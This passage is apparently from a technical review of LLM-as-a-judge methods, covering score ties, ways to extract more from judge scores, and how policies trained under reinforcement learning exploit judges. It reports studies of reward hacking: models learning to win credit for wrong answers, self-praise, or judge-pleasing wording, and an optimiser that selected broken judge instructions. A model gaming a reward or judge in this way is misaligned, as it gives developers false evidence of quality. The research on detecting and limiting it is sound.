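Zhang and colleagues varied how a judge reports its verdicts and measured both the tie rate and the performance of the resulting models. They trained two small models on medical and science questions, each with two different judges. One experiment compared true-or-false marks for each criterion with scores from 0 to 10. The finer scale lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge not used in training, scored the models trained with the finer scale higher in 10 of 16 test comparisons. That included seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B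 as the training judge, but only three of the eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Other results from the same experiments show that the tie rate alone is a poor guide. When the Qwen judge gave its verdict before its explanation, the tie rate rose in all four settings, in one case from 38.0% to 45.5%, but all eight test scores improved. In another setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave no explanation, which raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and left the test scores practically unchanged. Ties between equally good answers do no harm, and a judge that breaks ties wrongly may do more damage than one that leaves them.

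Zhang and colleagues also show that a judge need not saturate as selection gets stronger. In their best-of-n experiment, two models answered 200 medical and 200 science questions, and two judges each picked the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers. Each judge read the question's full rubric and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the chosen answers criterion by criterion. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the mean gain rose from 7.8 points at $n = 4$ to 17.2 at $n = 40$.

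That growth is about what the joint normal model predicts for a judge whose correlation with quality stays the same. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws is 1.03 for $n = 4$ and 2.16 for $n = 40$, so the gain should grow by a factor of 2.1, and the actual factor was 2.2. The conditions were favourable, though. The models were fairly weak, with average scores for a single answer between 26 and 55, so their answers could differ widely in quality. The final grader also used the same rubrics as the judges, so the experiment shows that the chosen answers met the rubrics better, not that people would prefer them.

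### Getting more out of the judge's scores

A judge may have information about tied answers that its scores leave out. Before a prompted model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and answer B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the mean is 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B.

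Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods across four judges and several formats, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On pairs from RewardBench, with pointwise scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, the results were:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
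| Accuracy with the mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied by the most likely score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those tied pairs | 72% | 69% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. With GPT-4o, for example, using the mean score raises accuracy on tied pairs by 22 points over a coin toss. Tied pairs make up 17% of the total, so this adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy. If the mean orders tied answers correctly much more often than chance, the judge's score distribution contained relevant information that its most likely score left out.

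Giving the judge more scores to choose from did not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%) and were less accurate (81.7%). Having the judge reason before it scores reduces the benefit of the mean, because the reasoning usually commits the judge to one score. On RewardBench, reasoning first cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Taking the mean also requires the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer. Averaging several sampled scores is a more expensive substitute, and in Landesberg's test it removed many ties but improved accuracy only slightly.

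### Comparing or ranking answers instead

Comparison forces the judge to consider differences that separate scores may hide. Yu tested this on 2,046 descriptions of simulated landing attempts. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each attempt from 0 to 10, compared attempts in pairs, and ranked whole groups. The oracle was the total reward that the simulator assigned to the rest of each attempt. The table gives accuracy on pairs, with ties counted as half:

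| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Pairs tied by scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge was better at ranking but worse at scoring, partly because it gave so many attempts the same few scores. It gave 731 attempts a 9 and 274 a 0, while its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. Even among untied pairs, Flash's scores ordered only about 61% correctly, a smaller share than its rankings got right across all pairs.

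Comparing answers had an advantage over scoring them mainly on clear differences, where it was 10 to 15 points. On the closest pairs, every format was near chance. In Landesberg's small best-of-4 tests, pairwise judging did no better than scoring.

### Supplying what the judge does not know

Changing the format cannot help a judge that lacks the information it needs. Yu's judges often disagreed with the simulator about attempts that ran out of time. In 76% of these, the craft was already standing still, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The fault was in the judges' instructions, which never mentioned engines, and changing the scale would not have corrected it. In the left-landing task, adding speed and leg contact to the descriptions raised accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but accuracy on near-equal crashes stayed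 at 53%.

More detailed criteria can supply some of the missing information, as when Fahimi and colleagues list the facts that a summary should keep. Harder criteria can also separate good answers that meet every item on an easier rubric. But neither kind of criteria helps if the judge cannot tell whether an answer meets them. Checking all the criteria in one call saves money but can produce more ties. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the tie rate from 26% to 64% when Qwen2.5-3B judged one model's science answers.

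Training a judge on close pairs can improve both its knowledge and how it uses its scale. Han and colleagues trained a judge on pairs that matched correct reasoning with a flawed copy for the same problem. On mathematics problems it had not seen, the judge scored the correct version higher in 99.15% of 1,887 pairs. Correct reasoning averaged 0.93 and flawed copies averaged 0.27. The same procedure generated the flaws in the training and test pairs, so accuracy on naturally occurring mistakes could be much lower.

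The trained judge was nevertheless more useful than the saturated 7B judge. The complete system solved 54.9% of programming test problems when the reward included the trained judge's scores, compared with 51.5% when it included the 7B judge's. A reward based only on whether the code worked gave 52.3%, so adding the saturated judge's scores brought no improvement.

A judge that seems to lack knowledge may instead be failing to express it. When Xie and colleagues had the 1.7-billion-parameter model write its verdicts on science answers, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.443, while a Probe reading the same model's activations scored 0.835. The model probably already contained much of the relevant information, although the Probe had also learned GPT-4o's grading standards from its training labels.

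The remedies differ greatly in cost. For 16 answers to one prompt, they require:

| Remedy | Judge calls | Helps with a coarse scale | Helps with missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the score distribution | 16, with access to probabilities | Yes | No |
| Average of five sampled scores | 80 | Yes | No |
| Ranking all answers together, in two orders | 2 long ones | Yes | No |
| Comparing every pair, in both orders | 240 | Yes | No |
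| Checking eight criteria separately | 128 | Yes | Only what the criteria state |
| Adding a reference answer or source document | 16 longer ones | No | Yes |
| Judge trained on close pairs | 16, after labelling and training | Yes | Only what the labels teach |

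## Checking the judge while a model is trained against it

An audit before training measures a judge on answers the untrained model writes. Training then moves the model (the "policy") towards whatever the judge accepts, including some wrong answers, so the judge can become unreliable even though nobody has changed it.

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers with obvious faults and 90% of wrong answers with subtle ones. If 10% of wrong answers have subtle faults before training, the false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. Training rewards wrong answers with subtle faults far more often than those with obvious ones. If each step multiplies the odds that a wrong answer has a subtle fault by 1.05, two-thirds of wrong answers have subtle faults after 60 steps. The false-positive rate is then about 62%, even though the judge would give any particular answer the same verdict as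 before.

### What to record during training

A developer can repeat a small version of the audit at fixed intervals:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts that the model will never train on, and use the same ones throughout.
2. Every 10 to 25 steps, have the current model answer them at the temperature that users will get.
3. Grade the answers with the training judge and with an oracle, or with a reference judge if there is no oracle.
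4. Plot both average scores, the gap between them, the training judge's false-positive rate, and the share of rubric criteria that it alone marks as met.
5. Read some of the answers on which the two graders disagree.

The share of criteria that only the training judge accepts, which Yang and colleagues call overclaim, is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. In their medical experiment, the two judges' verdicts after 600 steps of ordinary training were:

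| | Reference: met | Reference: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge: met | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Training judge: not met | 2.5% | 9.8% |

The training judge marks 87.7% of criteria as met, while the reference marks 48.7%. The 39.0-point gap is the overclaim, the 41.5% of criteria that only the training judge accepts, minus the 2.5% that only the reference accepts. Dividing the overclaim by the 51.3% of criteria that the reference rejects gives a false-positive rate of 81%. Overclaim falls whenever the model meets more criteria, even if the judge still accepts the same share of those the model fails.

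The developer should also count judge outputs that the software cannot read. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving scores. The software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken instructions.

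### Twelve pairings of model and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tracked false-positive rates through training. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Each run then used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against one of eight frozen judges. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its calibrated probability that the final answer was right. The study covered 12 pairings of model and judge, with two to four runs of each.

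Wang measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems at temperature 0 every 5 to 10 steps. Accuracy started at 33% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. To compute false-positive rates, Wang set a pass mark for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and kept that mark throughout.

| Judge | Model in training | Judge's AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
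|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 61% |
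| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 43% |

In all 11 pairings where Wang logged the share of held-out answers the judge accepted, that share grew. The 3B Qwen judge, for example, went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points, about one standard error, at any evaluation. A small real gain is possible, but there is no sign of the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw before performance declined.

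To check whether this training recipe could improve accuracy at all, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. The larger model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe can work, and the judges' rewards held this model back. The smaller model gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is too little to distinguish from zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may be due to the short training. The short training does not explain its collapse to 2% or 9% under the weakest judges, because nothing similar happened when the reward was for correct answers.

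Accuracy on the training samples would have been misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, including one where it went from 23% to 47%, but training had mostly made the model's random samples more like the answers it already gave at temperature 0. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger model had gained 23 points at temperature 1 but only 3.5 at temperature 0, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero.

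The oracle needed checking too. Some models stopped writing the final answer in the required format, so the original scoring program marked correct answers wrong. Even with a more lenient program, 17 of 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the program had marked wrong were correct, 12 of them from a single pairing.

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. Of the 220 that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 had a wrong plan and 54 had an arithmetic slip. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in 11 of the 12 pairings and about the same length in the other. A monitor that flagged only long or oddly formatted answers would have missed them.

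### Judge quality, or the gap between judge and model

Wang measures how deeply the model exploits a judge as

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Over the 12 pairings, the judge's initial AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with average depth in steps 101 to 150 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). In other words, judges that separated right from wrong better before training tended to lose less of that ability.

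One competing explanation is that a judge holds up as long as it is much more capable than the model in training. Wang defines this gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{model's accuracy}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The larger gap did not protect the judge in this comparison. The gap was 2.40 for the 3B Qwen judge with the smaller model and 1.49 for the 7B judge with the larger model. Yet exploitation reached a depth of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner with the 3B judge, and its final depth was 0.40 higher. Another comparison of two pairings, which Wang had chosen in advance, gave the same result.

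Even so, the experiment doesn't settle the question. The gap correlated with depth at −0.30, more weakly than AUC did, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. Because there are only two models, the gap is the logit of the AUC minus one of two constants, and the two explanations make similar predictions for most pairings.

The judge was also at least as large as the model in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang reports that Kenton and colleagues found that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. The pairing with the 0.6B judge barely tests this, because the judge solved nearly as many of the problems as the model did (58.5% compared with 61%). That judge's AUC was close to that of Llama-3.2-3B, but the model exploited it more deeply (0.98 compared with 0.80). The 0.6B judge also came from a different model family, which could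 explain the difference.

These results come from one task, with small models, judges that answer without reasoning first, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the pairings as independent, although the pairings share judges and models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the analyses and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

A developer can use initial AUC to choose among judges, but not to decide how long to trust one. In a follow-up test with three new judges, initial AUC predicted which would hold up best, though a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six. Even the best judge in the table accepted nearly half of all wrong answers by the end of training.

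### Rubric graders and a panel of stronger judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge in one pair of runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge in another. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test prompts. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and computed the share of those criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

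With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share also rose by about 25 points on medical prompts under GPT-4o-mini. The share can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer, so it should be read alongside the two judges' average scores. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the panel's score levelled off while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising.

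Results on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, support the panel. GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench answers by physicians' criteria. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept essentially all of its gain.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many false credits, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, claims that it only implied, or related content in place of the content required. Against medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 near 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. This difference of 4 to 6 points on ordinary answers gave little warning of how differently training with the two judges would turn out. (Each setting had only one run.)

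The panel misses whatever the rubric leaves out. On the medical run with the stronger judge, panel judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards including something, so longer answers tend to score higher. Judges without the rubric were explicitly told to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may have increased their preference for the original model. A developer should still have someone compare answers from early and late in training without the rubric.

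Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that requires no outside judge. The current model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer then computes

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model comes to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In each of the four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, at all three model sizes, stopping at its peak would have cost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for training to the end. But the signal only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

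### Biases that researchers added themselves

In ordinary training, several judge biases act at once and nobody knows when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, built an environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b,$$

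where $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on medical questions with four such features, using Qwen3.5-27B both to score the rubric and to detect the feature. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had visibly widened the gap between reward and rubric score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

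Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In-domain scores after training, on IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine, were lower in all six than with a reward that had no bonus:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began at step | Score after training | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
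| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Medicine | A particular tone | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The model tended to find a feature early if it already occurred about as often in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise, which early in training appeared mostly in bad answers, took more than 450 steps to find, so a clean curve at step 400 would have been falsely reassuring. A second judge-based benchmark, Arena-Hard, did not reliably show the damage either. The instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on it, higher than the 8.5 scored by the one trained without a bonus.

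Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the step where hacking began from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores alone. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, while two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six runs. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so it does not measure false alarms. The bonus was also large and consistent, so real biases may be harder to spot. The study did not test a remedy.

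### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout in August 2026. It removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose each criterion stays with probability $1-f$. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the answer's lead over its group is $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. Dropout multiplies the expected lead by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance

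$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose two answers both lead by 4, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1, with $\delta_k = 1$ for each. At $f = 0.5$ both expected leads are 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The reward therefore becomes less dependable for an answer that wins on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

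The training and reference judges were again GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the reference score at its peak in ordinary training and the averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Domain and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
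| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduces the late decline but does not prevent it. On science prompts, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to train with dropout.

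The gains on medical prompts may be mostly due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice with the 4B model, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, the second of which is no better than ordinary training. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together appears to add 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker run. The science gains for the 8B model are larger and more convincing, though they too rest on single runs.

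The training judge also does not become much stricter. At step 600 of the medical 8B run with 50% dropout, overclaim was 37.9%, down from 41.5%. The false-positive rate was still 79%, compared with 81%, so the improvement came mostly from answers that met more of the criteria.

### When an optimiser rewrites the prompt

The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. One agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reviewed contract clauses, and a language model acting as an optimiser kept rewriting the agent's instructions. A judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The new instructions had led it to phrase its explanations in the vocabulary the judge favoured.

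The test suites were small and each pass rate comes from one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. But rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, far too little to explain such a rise. Measuring the agent's precision separately exposed the problem.

Held-out cases alone would not have revealed that the system had learned to please the judge. They show whether a system has memorised its training cases, but wording that pleases the judge works on new cases too. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on training cases and 10.5 on held-out ones, which the paper presents as evidence of generalisation. But a judge graded both sets, so a similar rise on each would also be expected if the system had learned to please the judge.

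### Stopping, replacing or retraining

Stopping training takes the least work. The developer saves every checkpoint, smooths the reference curve over neighbouring ones, and stops when the curve has stayed below its best value for several evaluations. The checkpoint at the peak then becomes the final model. A rising false-positive rate alone does not justify stopping if the oracle's score is still improving. In 33 of Wang's 42 judge-trained runs, exploitation had reached a depth of 0.3 before accuracy on training samples peaked. Stopping also carries a risk, because a noisy dip can end a run that would have recovered. If the oracle's score never rises, as in Wang's experiment, there is no peak worth keeping and the developer needs a better judge.

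A stronger judge can extend useful training, as GPT-OSS-120B did, but it takes more compute to grade each answer and may share some of the old judge's errors. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B grade wrong answers that had passed the Qwen judges. It rejected most of those that had passed the 1.5B judge but accepted some that had passed the 3B and 7B judges. Resuming from a checkpoint before the decline is safer than resuming from the latest one, because the late model may produce few good answers for the new judge to reward. The developer should also rescore earlier checkpoints with the new judge, since the two judges' scores are not on the same scale. If the reference judge becomes the training judge, the run no longer has an independent check.

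Retraining the judge means labelling answers from the current model and training the judge to reject the wrong ones it has been accepting. There is little evidence on how well this works. According to Wang, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found that a hardened judge no longer accepted certain short strings that had fooled it, and its false positives stopped spiking in training. But Huang and colleagues found that more accurate mathematics verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning. A judge retrained on recent errors may also get worse on other answers, and the model will change again in response. If the new labels come from the reference judge, the training judge also learns the reference judge's mistakes, so agreement between the two becomes weaker evidence of quality.

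Every decision based on the reference score also puts some selection pressure on the reference judge. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.4 points, roughly what Wang got with 200 problems. The top checkpoint's score will then be 6.4 points too high on average. Choosing among 200 checkpoints from ten runs raises this to 9.3 points. Checkpoints graded on the same prompts have correlated errors, which makes the real inflation smaller. Using more prompts reduces it further but doesn't reduce the reference judge's own bias.

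Picking one of 20 checkpoints still puts far less pressure on a judge than thousands of training rewards do, so a reference judge can support a few such choices. The risk grows when the judge's comments are fed back into the system. In the prompt-rewriting work, a reviewing model sent its objections to the optimiser, which could revise up to three times, so a change that finally passed might have been better or just more likely to satisfy the reviewer. Six changes that this reviewer approved lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

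The developer can limit this by keeping the reference judge's explanations out of the training loop and using one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint. A different judge, or people, should then grade that checkpoint once on fresh prompts, and the developer should report that score.

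## How much a win-rate ranking varies under one judge

A ranking can change when the judge model changes, but also when the same judge runs again, sees the answers in a different order, follows different instructions, compares the models with a different anchor or grades answers to different prompts. Unless these effects are measured before the judge is replaced, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in ranking the new judge caused. The noise floor is the size of difference that reruns and prompt sampling alone can produce, and a lead smaller than that is weak evidence that one model is better.

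### What to vary, and in what order

The developer collects each model's answers once, keeps them fixed, and then changes one thing at a time:

1. Resample the prompts, using the verdicts already collected.
2. Rerun the judge at least five times with nothing changed.
3. Reverse the order of the two answers in every comparison.
4. Change the judge's instructions or output format, and run each version at least twice.
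5. Repeat the benchmark with a different anchor.

After each step, the developer records Kendall's tau with the original ranking, the change in each win rate, and the share of individual verdicts that changed. The first step needs no new comparisons, but each further run takes 5,000 for ten models and 500 prompts.

Unchanged reruns come before the other tests because every later test also includes rerun variation. If an unchanged rerun alters 10% of verdicts and reversing the order of the answers alters 12%, the order has had little effect. Reruns need to bypass any provider cache, because cached verdicts would hide the variation.

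### Sampling error from the prompts

If a model wins a share $p$ of its comparisons on $n$ prompts, its win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 500$ this is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way. A model that wins 52% of its comparisons with the anchor may well be no better than the anchor. (Ties make the error slightly smaller.)

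Now suppose that model A beats the anchor on 260 of 500 prompts and model B on 250. If each model had answered its own separate set of prompts, A's two-point lead would have a standard error of 3.2 points. But benchmarks give every model the same prompts. Say both models win on 180 of them, both lose on 170, A alone wins on 80 and B alone on 70. Only the last 150 prompts affect the difference, and its standard error is

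$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{500}}\sqrt{\frac{80+70}{500}-\left(\frac{80-70}{500}\right)^2} = 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. The interval is narrower because the two models tend to win and lose on the same prompts, for instance where the anchor's answer is poor. If their results were unrelated, using the same prompts would bring no gain. Even here the lead is unresolved, and a two-point lead would need about 3,000 prompts to reach two standard errors.

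Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, warns against two shortcuts for comparing two models. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores what they have in common and produces too many ties. Checking whether each interval excludes 50% only compares each model with the anchor. Models with win rates of 80% and 78% may both clearly beat the anchor and still be impossible to tell apart.

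A paired bootstrap avoids both errors. The developer draws a sample of 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed. They keep all models' verdicts on each drawn prompt together and recompute the ranking. After thousands of such samples, the share in which A stays ahead of B shows how secure the lead is. Ayyagari calls a pair unresolved if this share is below 95%.

### When a few votes decide the leader

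Another test is to find how few verdicts must be removed to change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' Bradley-Terry strengths. They then remove the votes that support the leader most and refit the ranking without them. Every reversal they report is therefore real, although the search can miss some.

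Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. In a set of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two votes. MT-Bench rankings were considerably more robust, which they attribute to its expert annotators and carefully built prompts. Rankings from human votes and from language-model judges were about equally fragile.

This is a worst case, since votes lost at random would almost never be exactly those. When one or two votes decide the leader, its margin is far below the sampling error, and an ordinary confidence interval would also show a tie. With larger samples the two tests can disagree. A model that wins 50.45% of 50,000 votes is two standard errors above 50%, yet removing 450 of its wins, or 0.9% of the votes, erases the lead. Chance is unlikely to explain that lead, but a small group of unusual voters could.

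### Rerunning the same judge

A judge running on a cloud service can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its temperature is set to 0 and its version is fixed. Ayyagari measured this variation but did not test its possible causes, which he suggests include rounding differences that depend on how the provider batches requests. Four judges graded ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families, ten times each, with the models' answers held fixed. The prompts were 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval, and each benchmark had its own anchor.

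The flip rate in the table is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison, where a change from a win to a tie counts as a flip. A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours. The last three columns show how many of these pairs the bootstrap left unresolved on Arena-Hard when it resampled prompts, reruns or both.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval | Unresolved: prompts | Unresolved: reruns | Unresolved: both |
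|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The judges differ mainly in how many comparisons get different verdicts from one run to another. Gemini, the main judge in the study, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and Haiku did so on only about 0.4%. For each judge, two runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once.

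Most of this noise averages out over a benchmark. If a judge's flip rate is $f$ and its changes on different prompts are independent, reruns add an error to the average model's win rate of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}.$$

For Gemini on Arena-Hard this comes to 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 points from sampling the prompts. Gemini's top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the anchor to losing to it. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard, and four of nine on AlpacaEval, were unresolved. Prompt sampling accounts for nearly all of these, so they would stay unresolved even if the judge always gave the same verdicts. Only more prompts can resolve them.

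Some of the other judges were less consistent. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how an exact tie is broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five also changed often, despite its very low flip rate, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Each judge ranked the same model first in every run.

On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer alone from 1 to 10, Gemini gave an average score of 9.58, which left little room for scores to differ between models. For the same pair of models and the same first-turn question, the result (which model scored higher, or a tie) differed between two runs 5.4% of the time with Gemini as judge and 14.7% with Sonnet 4.6.

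The flip rates are probably too low because Ayyagari did not disable caching. Differences in caching could also explain part of Haiku's stability. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, and its flip rate may differ at the normal setting. The number of unresolved pairs depends on how close these ten models are to one another.

### Reversing the order of the answers

The strength of position bias varies from judge to judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could easily produce. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in SummEval, a collection of summaries, where Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them.

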